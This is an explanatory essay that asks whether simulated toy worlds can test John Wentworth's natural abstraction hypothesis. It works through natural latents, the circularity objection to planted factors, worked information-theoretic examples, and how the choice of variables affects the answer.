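# Can simulated worlds built by people test whether abstractions are natural?

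## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the simulations proposed to test it

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what someone needs for some range of predictions. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has compact high-level abstractions, that very different kinds of mind learn to use roughly the same ones, and that these are the concepts people already have, such as trees, cars or temperature. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has developed the idea since about 2020 as part of work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want.

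The standard example is a gas in a closed box. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description would list the position and velocity of each one. An observer who had that list for the left-hand end of the box could use almost none of it to predict anything about the right-hand end, because collisions scramble the individual motions long before any trace of them gets across. The temperature, which can be computed from the list, would still help, because it is the same at both ends once the gas has settled. In *The Plan* (2025), one of a series of yearly research updates, Wentworth gives the full set of useful quantities as energy, number of particles and volume, and stresses that the set does not depend on the observer. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all predict from the same quantities if they had even the slightest uncertainty about the starting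 positions.

A gas at equilibrium is about the easiest case, and physicists had solved it long before anyone spoke of natural abstractions. Wentworth's bet is that most of the world resembles it. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he uses the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles, yet six numbers fix its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. In both cases, only a small part of the information about one region of the world makes a difference to regions far away. The abstraction is that small part, which Wentworth calls information relevant at a distance.

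A further claim is that different minds will settle on the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review and critique of Wentworth's programme, explains the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, since noise washes out their effects before they reach it, but it does need to track where the cat is and which way it is heading. A creature with quite different goals would want the same two facts. Wentworth also points to how quickly children learn words. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and a learner with no prior leaning towards any way of sorting them would need about that many labelled examples to learn "apple", whereas babies need one or two. That is good evidence that people come to language with a short list of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence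 about minds unlike ours, because babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

### Three claims and three experiments

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, announced a project to test the hypothesis and split it into three sub-claims, each with its own kind of experiment.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Wentworth proposed testing this by running a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, then checking whether the information that reaches distant parts of the simulation is low-dimensional.

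Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. The experiment uses the same kind of simulation, but the final check is whether a person would recognise the resulting summaries.

Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The proposed test was to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment "with known abstractions", then inspect the trained system for a model built from those abstractions.

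Unlike the other two experiments, the convergence experiment requires the experimenter to specify in advance what the learner should find, in order to compare that with what it does find. Much of the later argument depends on this difference. In a realistic low-level simulation, the code specifies only where the particles are and how they push on each other. It doesn't specify which summary to find, or that one exists. If the information reaching distant parts turned out to be nearly as complicated as the system itself, the experimenter would learn that abstractability fails for that system.

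There are two ways to get such a key. Wentworth's plan seems to be to calculate it. The project would first develop algorithms that compute the abstractions of a simulated system from its low-level rules, and "an obvious next step" would be to train a few models on that same system. The easier way is to write the key into a toy world, a simulated environment much simpler than reality whose rules its builder fully knows. For example, the code can pick a shape, a colour and a position and then draw the corresponding picture. The shape, colour and position are designated factors, variables that the builder wrote into the generating code and treats as the right answer. Both methods let the experimenter truthfully speak of known abstractions, but only the first derives them from rules in which they don't appear.

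The calculation route is hard, which is partly why the other one is tempting. The obvious method of finding information at a distance would require evaluating integrals over an enormous number of noise variables. Even writing the answer down is a problem, as in an example from Wentworth that Chan, Lang and Jenner quote. A table recording how patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on patches in another part grows exponentially with the number of patches. With ten possible states per patch and a hundred patches, it would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The plan also called for an efficient way to check whether a trained system had learned a particular abstraction, which did not exist either.

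Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims about the actual world, and Wentworth wrote in the 2021 post that they would ultimately need testing there, not just in simulations. Convergence looked more like something to prove, with experiments helping to identify which theorems were worth proving. The plan was to train various systems in various environments, see which abstractions they learned, build a theory that fit, and test it on new cases. The end goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in any environment and outputs its abstractions in a standard form. The ultimate test was to run this algorithm on the real world and see whether it produced human concepts. A reader who later reviewed the post complained that it gave little idea of what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair for the convergence experiment, because the post doesn't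 specify how similar two learners' summaries must be or which learners ought to agree. When asked in the AXRP interview which class of agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

### Natural latents

Most of all, the 2021 plan lacked a precise definition of what to look for. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supplies one. A latent variable is a quantity that a model does not directly observe but uses to explain its observations, as a doctor uses "infection" to explain a fever and a cough. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies two conditions with respect to the parts of some system.

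The first is mediation: given the variable, the parts are statistically independent. Anyone who already knows the temperature of the gas learns nothing more about the right-hand end by inspecting molecules at the left. The second is redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine the variable, at least approximately. A thermometer in any corner of the box gives the same reading. In symbols, redundancy is the condition

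H(latent | part) ≤ ε, for every part,

where H is entropy, the average number of bits of information an observer would still need to pin down the latent after seeing the part, and ε (epsilon) is a small allowance for error. When ε is zero, each part fixes the latent exactly. Mediation has an error of its own, also in bits. For a system of two parts, it is the amount of information that one part still carries about the other after the observer has learned the latent.

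A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. The complete list of molecules in the left half of the box mediates between the two halves, because someone who has the list already knows everything about the left half. But the list is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the right half. A crude label such as "hot" or "cold" can be determined from either half, except near the borderline, but it does not make the halves independent, because a very hot left half still points to a very hot right half.

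Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem connects the two conditions by showing that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. The argument is simplest with two parts and no error. Let M be a mediator between the left and right halves, and let R be a variable that an observer could work out from either half alone. Once the value of M is fixed, the halves are independent, so a quantity worked out from the left half can always match one worked out from the right half only if it never varies. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M, which is what it means for M to determine R.

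With errors, the conclusion loosens by a known amount:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red is the redundancy error. ε_red appears twice, once because the left half does not quite determine R and once because the right half does not either. ε_med accounts for any information the halves still share given M. These error terms are valuable for experiments because no real or simulated system will meet the conditions exactly.

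In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which amounts to the face that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the parts. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch gives it exactly and the second batch almost always has the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

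A rough calculation shows where that figure comes from. The medians are likely to disagree only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the doubtful zone around one half is about 0.06 wide. Inside that zone the observer lacks roughly one bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all biases. With 0.058 as the value of ε_red, the formula bounds the uncertainty left in the median, once the bias is known, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is smaller, because the first batch gives its own median without error and so only one of the two ε_red terms is needed. The median does not determine the bias in return, because knowing that most flips were heads gives little information about whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

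A natural latent is redundant, so by the theorem every other mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, up to error, and are in that sense the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, each using a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between those parts. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob might be using the raw state of either part as his variable, since each is a mediator. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is redundancy.

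This theorem is the closest the programme has to an explanation of why different minds should agree, but it has several limits that matter for a simulated test. Many systems have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only where the parts share some quantity that is always equal between them and are otherwise independent. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, which critics regard as a large assumption. The theorem covers only what information a variable contains, not how a learner uses it. A neural network that memorised the whole left half of the box would have a mediator that included the temperature, but nobody would say that the network had the concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited internal bandwidth to keep the natural latent and discard the rest, but this is an unproven intuition that still has to be tested by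 experiment.

### Whether anyone has run the tests

Two years after the announcement, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that "there still haven't been major empirical tests", although testing had been the original reason for developing the theory. They noted that in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had sounded optimistic about experiments. They also doubted that the theory was the best way to get an answer, since researchers studying the insides of neural networks were already finding out, without it, how far different networks learn the same things.

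Wentworth did not dispute this, but replied that the work aimed to reach the right answers quickly, leaving impressive and defensible demonstrations for later, and that experiments were worth running insofar as they served that aim. Wentworth had run some the previous summer, simple checks on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and added that the theory's unresolved details made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. This is reasonable, since natural latents were defined only later. It also means that in 2023 the hypothesis rested on examples and argument, as the three critics had said. One of them later stood by the criticisms and observed that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before.

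There have been few results since then. In late 2023 and early 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would work by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. It did not work very well, they learned little from the failure, and they came to regard the project as a mistake. Several weeks on fluid mechanics produced nothing notable. In *The Plan* Wentworth suggests a research direction close to the convergence experiment, which is to train several network architectures on images or video of real physical systems and look for convergence in what they represent and how. Wentworth calls this area "much more wide open" than the study of physical systems themselves, and the update contains no results from such an experiment. An online survey of alignment research estimates, in its entry on *Natural abstractions*, that between one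 and ten full-time researchers work on the subject, and most of the output it lists is theory.

The closest recent work, from outside the programme, is *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). They assembled ten simulated systems, each with a high-level explanation that they consider uncontroversial. They mapped the low-level variables to the high-level ones by hand and made deliberately broken versions of each explanation. They then tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the sound explanations from the broken ones. Only causal metrics, which change something in the detailed system and check that the summary changes to match, did this reliably. Even these succeeded only if they also disturbed the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. A new metric introduced in the paper passed every test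 and could converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

The work by Méloux and colleagues is a step towards a tool the 2021 plan called for, a practical check on whether a proposed summary fits a system. It gives no evidence about convergence, because they used metrics to grade explanations that people had supplied in advance and trained no learners to find them. Within Wentworth's own programme, nobody appears to have reported a major run of the third experiment, in which an experimenter trains several different learners on a simulated world and compares what they find with abstractions already known.

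## The argument that a designed world only returns what its builder put in

Suppose an experimenter builds a toy world around a hidden variable, trains a learner on it and later finds that variable inside the learner. The obvious objection is that the experimenter put it there. With its premises numbered, the argument goes like this:

1. The builder picks the variables that generate the world.
2. The world's regularities follow from that choice.
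3. The experiment counts as a success if the learner recovers those variables.

So success shows only that the learner found what the builder put in. A builder with other interests would have put in something else, and the learner would have found that instead.

Premise 1 holds for every simulation, but premise 3 does not. In a particle simulation, the generating variables are positions and velocities, but the valuable result would be a learner that worked out temperature, which appears nowhere in the code. The objection applies only when the learner is scored on recovering a factor that the builder designated.

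Premise 2 is true in the sense that a program and its random draws fix everything that happens in the simulation, but the builder may not know what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of simulation as a way to explore mathematical models that analytic methods cannot handle. People run such programs to find out what the rules imply.

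A simulation described in the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* surprised both Wentworth and the reader who wrote it. Wentworth had suggested simulating some realistic objects and computing how much each final position and velocity shifts after a small change to each starting one. The dominant patterns in the resulting table of numbers ought to pick out whole objects. The reader tried this with a simple particle simulation. The arrangement looked stable, but in runs of more than 1,000 steps with hundreds of particles, the numbers exploded, as they would in a chaotic system.

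In a toy world with three or four named factors, though, the builder usually does understand the rules completely. Premise 2 has a different weakness there, because a builder can build a variable into the world without making it natural.

### Two worlds, one natural factor

In World A, the builder tosses a fair coin and records the result as a bit. The world has two parts, each a row of 25 cells. The builder copies the bit into all 50 cells and then flips each cell independently with probability 0.1. The learner sees only the cells, and the designated factor is the original bit.

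Two or three cells in each row will usually be wrong, so a majority vote within either row recovers the bit. The vote fails only if at least 13 of the 25 cells have flipped, which happens about once in six million rows. The redundancy error, which is the uncertainty about the bit that remains after seeing one row, averages less than a millionth of a bit. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips in one row are independent of the flips in the other. The planted bit is therefore a natural latent to a very close approximation.

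In World B, the builder tosses two fair coins and puts one result in the left part and the other in the right part. The designated factor is their parity, which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. Redundancy fails as badly as it can, because either bit alone gives no information about the parity. Mediation also fails as badly as it can, because the two parts are independent, but once the parity is known, each one determines the other.

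The parity can fairly be called a generating variable, even though the builder only computed it afterwards, because the program can easily be rewritten to generate it first. The builder can toss one coin for the parity and another for the left bit, then set the right bit to whichever value gives that parity. All four combinations are still equally common, so no learner could tell which program had produced the data. Whether a variable appears in the generating code depends on how someone wrote the program, and it can leave no trace in the world that the program generates.

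| World | Uncertainty about the factor after seeing one part | Dependence between the parts after learning the factor |
|---|---|---|
| World A, 25 copies in each part | 0.0000009 bits | 0 bits |
| World A, 5 copies in each part | 0.043 bits | 0 bits |
| World A, 1 copy in each part | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| World B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The middle rows of the table show that the naturalness in World A comes from repeated copying. With only one noisy copy in each part, the same bit from the same coin is a poor natural latent, because either part leaves almost half a bit of uncertainty about it. If the builder of World B copied the parity 25 times into each of two new rows, the parity would become natural too.

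Something similar can happen outside simulations. A commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that an unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because it then helps predict things far away. Wentworth agreed and gave an example without agents. If the earth were destroyed and a single tree survived, much of that tree's genetic sequence would not help predict anything far away. When there are many similar trees, an observer can learn about all the others from one tree's sequence.

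So Premise 2 needs amending. The regularities follow from everything the builder chose, including how many copies to make and how much noise to add, and choosing a factor determines very little by itself. An experimenter can therefore calculate both error terms for a designated factor before training anything. If the factor fails the conditions, as parity does, a learner that ignores it is still consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis. In World B, the ideal predictor of the right bit from the left one stores nothing, so an experiment that counted recovery of the parity as success would mark that predictor as a failure.

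Information that exists only in a combination of parts, like the parity, is called synergistic information. A commenter on an essay by Wentworth and Lorell asked how a theory built on redundancy could deal with it. *Natural Abstractions* reports a partial answer. Wentworth did not find the standard way of dividing information into redundant, unique and synergistic portions useful, because it deals with small systems and the theory is about large ones.

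Making the world larger does not by itself remove the problem. If the builder tosses 50 coins and designates the parity of all 50, any 49 of them still reveal nothing about it. Adding noise helps much more. If each of the 50 cells flips with probability 0.1 before anyone looks, the parity of the observed cells matches the true parity only about seven times in a million more often than a coin toss would, while the 50 noisy cells of World A still reveal the planted bit almost perfectly. This is a fair reason to expect parity-like factors to matter little in a noisy physical world, and to be suspicious of a toy world whose answer key contains one.

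### Why a good predictor has to find the planted bit

The objection is stronger in World A, even though it has a factor that really is natural and so looks like the right place to run the experiment.

Suppose a learner reads the left row, forms an internal state, and uses that state to predict the right row. A standard score for the predictions is the average number of bits needed to write down the right row using them. The lowest possible score is 12.72 bits without the left row and 11.72 bits with it. The one bit saved by reading the left row is the result of the coin toss.

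If the learner's state keeps all the information the left row carries about the right row, then the two rows are independent given the state, which makes the state a mediator. By a theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, a mediator determines any variable that is redundant across the parts. The uncertainty left about the planted bit is therefore at most twice the redundancy error, which is less than two millionths of a bit. This bound does not depend on the learner's architecture, training method or goals.

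The result holds approximately for imperfect learners. A learner that scores 11.77 bits is 0.05 bits short of the best score, so its state can leave at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Someone who could read the state perfectly would then guess the bit wrongly no more than 2.5% of the time. So if an experimenter trains two very different networks in World A and both predict well, their scores already imply that both contain the planted bit, and detecting it in them is not a separate finding.

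The original objection was that the learner found what the builder put in. A stronger version is that any learner that predicted well would have had to find it. This would be true whether or not learners in general converge on the same concepts, so the learner's success is hardly evidence that they do.

The test is also very easy to pass. A learner that copies all 25 cells into memory passes without abstracting anything, because anyone can compute the bit from that copy.

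### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a learner that already predicts well, so whether real training produces one is an empirical question. In World A, a majority vote is enough to predict well, and almost any training method should learn it. Harder worlds may contain natural latents that take impractical amounts of data or computation to learn. One reader who reviewed *Natural Abstractions* thought the programme needed to engage with learning theory, because a claim about what all minds learn depends on what they can learn.

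Experiments can also measure what else the learner stores. A state that holds only the planted bit contains one bit of information about the left row, while a verbatim copy contains 12.72. Both count as mediators under the theorem, but the difference between them is most of what people mean by having an abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell expect limited bandwidth to push learners towards the small state, and World A is convenient for testing this because the experimenter knows exactly how many bits are superfluous. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that independence conditions alone would lead learners to the small state, since nothing in them discourages a learner from using 100 nearly redundant dimensions where one would do. The same commenter distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which compact summaries exist and help, from a "unique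 abstraction hypothesis", on which there is only one such summary for different minds to find. Recovering the bit supports at most the useful abstraction hypothesis.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the learner encodes the bit, and ordinary inspection could not detect the bit in some encodings. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the extreme example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in the input, in the sense the theorem uses.

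World A allows a milder version. One internal unit of a network could record the parity of the first 24 cells in the row. The 24 copies of the planted bit cancel out, so this unit depends only on the noise and is close to a fair coin toss. A second unit could record whether the majority vote agrees with the first. Either unit alone carries almost no information about the planted bit, but together they determine it. The learner's state is then a copy of World B. Training would probably never produce such an encoding, but the theorem does not support that guess.

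A related ambiguity appears when the builder plants more than one factor. Suppose the builder copies two bits, called shape and colour, 25 times each into both parts. The natural latent is the pair. A learner that stored the shape and whether shape and colour match would have exactly the same information as one that stored the shape and the colour. *Natural Abstractions* criticises the existing mathematics for defining all the redundant information at once without dividing it into individual concepts.

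Wentworth conjectures that the available concepts are roughly discrete. The example in the comments on the 2021 post is a scatter of points in six clumps. Different algorithms may find six clusters, two rows, or three columns, but Wentworth does not expect a continuum of answers in between. The conjecture could fail in a designed world, so it is worth testing in one.

When a reader asked Wentworth whether convergence could just mean that different systems make the same predictions and recommendations, he said no, because systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures, and the hypothesis is about those structures. By that standard, showing that the bit is present is only the first step of an experiment in World A.

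### Calibrating a thermometer

The best reply to the circularity argument is that designed worlds serve only to calibrate Wentworth's abstraction thermometer. On this view, the experimenter calibrates it on toy worlds with known answers, then applies it to the real world to see whether it identifies trees and cars. All the evidence for naturalness comes from this second step, and the result can't be attributed to a builder because nobody designed the real world.

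As a matter of logic the reply works. Its difficulty is that everything now depends on whether the calibration carries over.

Thermometers show what calibration can and cannot do. A maker marks the level of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water, and the readings in between are trustworthy because mercury expands smoothly over that range. Below about −39 °C the mercury freezes and the scale no longer gives the temperature, however carefully the maker marked it. Wentworth has also pointed out that thermometers work only because one number for each object happens to predict which of two touching objects will warm up. If heat instead flowed from red things to blue things, from blue to green and from green back to red, calibration would not help, because there would be no temperature to measure.

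Designed worlds are good for measuring an instrument's sensitivity and its rate of false alarms. The signal in World A gets fainter as the number of copies drops from 25 to 5 to 1, so an experimenter can find where the instrument stops detecting it. World B works as a blank sample, in which a sound instrument should find no real abstraction. An instrument that reports the parity has a fault, which a benchmark made only of worlds with something to find would never expose.

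Calibration of this kind leaves two questions open. The first is whether minds think in natural latents. If the experimenter derives the answer key from the definition of a natural latent, agreement with the key shows only that the instrument measures natural latents, which could be the wrong thing to measure. The second is whether the instrument stays accurate outside the range where it was calibrated, and the programme has already had trouble with this.

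By early 2021 Wentworth had a method that worked on linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, and planned to extend it to more complicated systems by treating small regions as approximately linear. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the September 2021 update, Wentworth reports that this "ran straight into a brick wall" because of chaos. A chaotic system's path eventually comes back arbitrarily close to where it started, and you can see this only by following the whole loop. A linear approximation covers a small box around one point on the path, so it cannot show which information chaos destroys and which survives. The gas in a box, the standard example of a natural abstraction, is chaotic, so a method that passed every linear test would still have been no use on it.

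Later attempts to compute abstractions worked better on a large trained network than on a very simple designed world. *Appendix Natural Abstractions*, a companion to the 2023 critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, quotes Wentworth's summary of two experiments that nobody had written up. In the first, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade separately looked for a way to compute the abstractions of the Game of Life, and neither made much progress. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and people who watch it quickly start to name recurring shapes, such as the "glider" that crawls across the grid. In the second experiment, Wentworth calculated abstractions "local" to parts of an image-generating network, and that worked quite well.

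Wentworth has since changed position on how much toy worlds matter. In a later reply to readers, Wentworth wrote that the normal procedure is to find some signal inside a trained system, by any method, and then check whether it satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions. Computing an environment's natural latents in advance is useful mainly when a researcher needs to rule out any better candidate, for instance when designing a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a system. Wentworth had earlier thought this was the central case, but in the reply called it somewhat atypical.

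The change weakens the circularity objection, because checking a candidate requires no answer key. Anyone who does build a toy world must show that the designated factor satisfies the conditions so tightly that nothing else could compete with it. With 25 copies in each part, the margin for a competitor is negligible. With five, another mediator could leave up to 0.086 bits of uncertainty about the planted bit, and with one, the bound is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. When a reader asked how to carry out the check in a large network, whether by sampling data or by analysing the mechanism, the question was still open.

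### Why failure tells more than success

In an easy world, a learner's failure is stronger evidence against convergence than its success is evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that learners generally converge and that they don't. Suppose also that World A is so easy that a learner would recover the bit 99% of the time if the convergence claim were true and 95% of the time if it were false. A success would raise this person's confidence in the claim from 50% to 51%. A failure would lower it to 17%, because failure is five times as likely if the claim is false. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever both sides expect the learner to succeed.

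Failure in World A is also unusually easy to diagnose, because the theorem connects prediction with recovery. If the learner predicts almost perfectly but the experimenter cannot find the bit, the bit is there and the search method missed it. If the learner predicts badly, training has fallen short. Diagnosis is much harder in a world without a calculated answer, such as the Game of Life. Failure there could mean that the algorithm was poor, that the definition did not suit the system, or that gliders are not natural latents over the parts the researchers chose.

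*Natural Abstractions* mentions a case of this kind. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, a task with completely known rules. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order, so neither messy data nor different training data can explain the result. This does not refute the natural latents theorem, which concerns information rather than how it is represented. But it counts against the stronger idea that different minds will hold a concept in recognisably the same form. If the networks had all learned the same representations, that would have supported the idea much less than the actual result weakens it.

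Failure counts against the hypothesis only in a world where the hypothesis predicts success. World B shows one way to get this wrong. Another is to make the world so small that the learner has no reason to abstract. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay from 2024, observes that a system able to model every detail can do without abstractions, and that people use them partly because brains are finite. The essay's own toy environment is a 6 by 6 grid of black or white pixels, which any network that can hold 36 bits can store whole. If a network did that, a defender could fairly answer that the hypothesis is about learners under pressure to use few resources. Wentworth has said that the relevant class of learners has something to do with limited computation and with evolution, defined broadly enough to include the usual method of training neural networks. An experimenter who wants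 failure to count should therefore fix a memory limit in advance, low enough to rule out copying and high enough for the learner to store the planted factor.

### Which sub-claims a designed world can bear on

Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems in the actual universe have compact summaries of what matters far away. A designed world can show that such summaries are possible, but nobody doubted that. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that plenty of mathematical structures lack them, and a builder can make worlds with or without them. In World A, one bit summarizes a row of 25 cells. If the builder set every cell by its own coin flip and copied the whole row without noise, the summary would be as large as the row.

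A randomly generated world answers this argument slightly better than one with planted structure. After the 2021 post, Wentworth ran an experiment on a randomly laid out network of linearly linked variables. According to a newsletter summary posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, two distant regions of 110 variables each shared information with only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. No one had written that number into the program. But the result is about random linear networks, and it leaves open whether rivers and cells behave the same way.

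A designed world is least useful for testing the sub-claim of human-compatibility. If the builder writes shape and colour into the code, a learner that recovers them has matched human concepts in a world built from those concepts. As the newsletter pointed out, people have no everyday concepts for the parts of the random network, so there is nothing to compare with the summaries there.

The argument is weaker against the convergence claim, which says that if an environment has natural abstractions, a wide variety of learners will come to use them. A builder can meet that condition by deliberately planting the factor, so the complaint that it was planted loses most of its force. The experimenter can then learn how much of what the theorem predicts holds in actual training, how much extra information different learners keep, and whether they divide and encode the rest in the same way.

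However, people also influence the results by choosing the learners. Ten networks with similar designs and the same training method may agree because of those similarities. Making the learners differ as much as possible in architecture, memory, training method and goal would test convergence better than making the world more elaborate.

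## Whether the choice of observed variables decides the answer

Even a builder who plants no factor decides which variables make up the world and which of them the learner can sense. For this reason, the particle simulation may not escape the circularity argument, even though temperature appears nowhere in its code. Temperature is a natural latent only with respect to certain parts, such as the left and right halves of the box, and the experimenter has to choose the parts. Such a division of a system into separate variables is called a partition. If a different partition would have given a different answer, the experimenter has influenced the result without planting anything.

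Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, object that every definition of natural abstraction then available depends on the choice of variables. The first picks out the information that reaches distant regions. It needs a chain of variables connecting one region to another, so the summary depends on where the theorist draws the boundaries between them. The second starts with a list of variables, resamples them one at a time given the values of all the others, and keeps whatever information survives many resamplings. The third looks for the smallest variable that, once known, makes everything on the list independent. Where a natural latent exists, it is that variable. Part of the appeal of the second and third definitions was that nobody has to say which variables are neighbours, but both still require someone to choose the list.

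Even trivial edits to the list of variables change which information counts as redundant. If a variable is listed twice, every detail of it becomes redundant, including details that nothing else in the world depends on. If two variables are merged into one, the information they shared no longer counts as redundant between them.

### The same two particles in two sets of coordinates

The critics' more interesting example has two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. It is easier to follow with numbers. Toss a fair coin to choose a sign s, which is +1 or −1, and place the particles at

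x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Someone who sees one particle and guesses the sign from it will be wrong about three times in 100,000. Once the sign is known, the positions are independent, because the noise terms are. The sign is therefore a very good natural latent over the two positions.

A physicist might instead describe the same pair by its centre of mass and its separation:

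c = (x₁ + x₂)/2 = s + (n₁ + n₂)/2

d = x₁ − x₂ = n₁ − n₂

The sign cancels out of the separation. Suppose the noise terms are 0.2 and −0.1. If the sign is +1, the particles sit at 1.2 and 0.9, with centre 1.05 and separation 0.3. If the sign is −1, they sit at −0.8 and −1.1, with centre −0.95 and separation still 0.3. Describing the particles by their centre c and separation d loses no information, since x₁ = c + d/2 and x₂ = c − d/2. But the sum and difference of two independent Gaussian noises with equal variance are independent, so the centre and the separation are independent too.

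| Description of the pair | Information the two coordinates share | Uncertainty about the sign after seeing the first coordinate | Uncertainty about the sign after seeing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions | just under 1 bit | 0.00013 bits | 0.00013 bits |
| Centre of mass and separation | 0 bits | under 0.0000001 bits | 1 bit |

The centre and the separation are completely independent only because the two particles' noise has equal variance. If the second particle's noise had twice the standard deviation of the first's, the centre and the separation would share about 0.3 bits. Those bits would be only about the noise, so the separation would still give no information about the sign.

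Redrawing gives the same result. If an experimenter holds x₁ at 1.2 and redraws x₂, the new value almost certainly lands near +1, and the sign typically stays the same for thousands of such steps. If the experimenter holds the separation at 0.3 and redraws the centre, the new centre is near −1 half the time, so one step is enough to lose all information about the original sign.

Suppose Alice and Bob, the two agents in the theorem on natural latents, each use one of the two descriptions. Alice models the positions and explains their agreement with a hidden sign. Bob models the centre and the separation, which are already independent, so he needs no hidden variable. They make identical predictions about every possible state of the pair, yet Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's, because Bob doesn't have one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that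 the agents "can agree (or converge) on some way to break up ...", where X stands for the observations on which the two agents make the same predictions. Their predictions about other observations may differ. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the pieces of X as separated in space or time, but their mathematics does not require this.

Bob may still notice the sign, because his centres of mass fall into two clumps, one near +1 and one near −1, which many learners would find. But he would have found it from the distribution of a single variable, and that does not count towards the sign being a natural latent.

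The same trick works on World A, the toy world with 25 noisy copies of a coin toss in each of two rows. Suppose the builder keeps the left row but replaces each cell of the right row with a record of whether it matches the cell opposite. Both cells are copies of the planted bit, so the bit cancels, and the new right row gives no information about it. Mediation also fails, because the two rows now share about 0.21 bits per cell given the bit, or 5.3 bits in total. This change is reversible and takes one line of code, yet it turns the planted bit from a nearly perfect natural latent into a variable that fails both conditions. The builder of an image dataset with named factors faces the same kind of choice of coordinates.

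### Arbitrary parts and arbitrary properties

Readers of Wentworth's posts have also raised this problem. In an example Wentworth has used, an artist draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy of only the green ones. The friend adds new purple lines. The green lines are then a natural latent between the two pictures, because both pictures contain them and nothing else connects the two. One reader objected that this lets arbitrary things satisfy the conditions. Another answered that the arbitrary element was the choice of those two pictures. If many artists copied the lines, and most buyers of such paintings were business owners, seeing the lines on a stranger's wall would be evidence that the stranger owned a business.

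The answer is correct, but the definition still depends on a prior decision about which parts of the world to compare. The two conditions can show that a variable qualifies for given parts, but not which parts are worth comparing.

A second exchange was about how to define "dog". Wentworth wants to use the general statistical properties of dogs, which sounds circular because someone has to know which animals to count. He replies that clustering algorithms routinely handle this kind of circularity. They guess which points belong together, compute the typical features of each group, reassign the points and repeat, and they usually settle on one of a few solutions. A reader answered that this moves the problem from the choice of objects to the choice of properties. People look at fur, barks and genomes because they already know what dogs are like, and they could have measured endlessly many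 other properties.

Wentworth agreed that the choice of properties is a separate problem. The hope is that the choice doesn't much matter, since clustering animals by genome and clustering them by face and fur produces the same groups. This is good evidence of agreement among properties that people already find sensible, but the set of all possible properties behaves very differently.

Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969, in what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. Two yes-or-no features of birds, white and long-necked, allow four kinds of bird. Any property built from the two features with "and", "or" and "not" amounts to a choice of which of the four kinds have it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. Two birds of different kinds share a property when both their kinds have it. Each of the other two kinds may or may not have it, so the birds share 2² = 4 properties.

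So any two distinct kinds share exactly four properties. A white long-necked bird and a white short-necked one share "white", "white or long-necked", "white or short-necked" and the property that every bird has. A white long-necked bird and a grey short-necked one have no listed feature in common, but they also share four, including "white if and only if long-necked". If every property counts equally, any two distinct kinds are equally similar.

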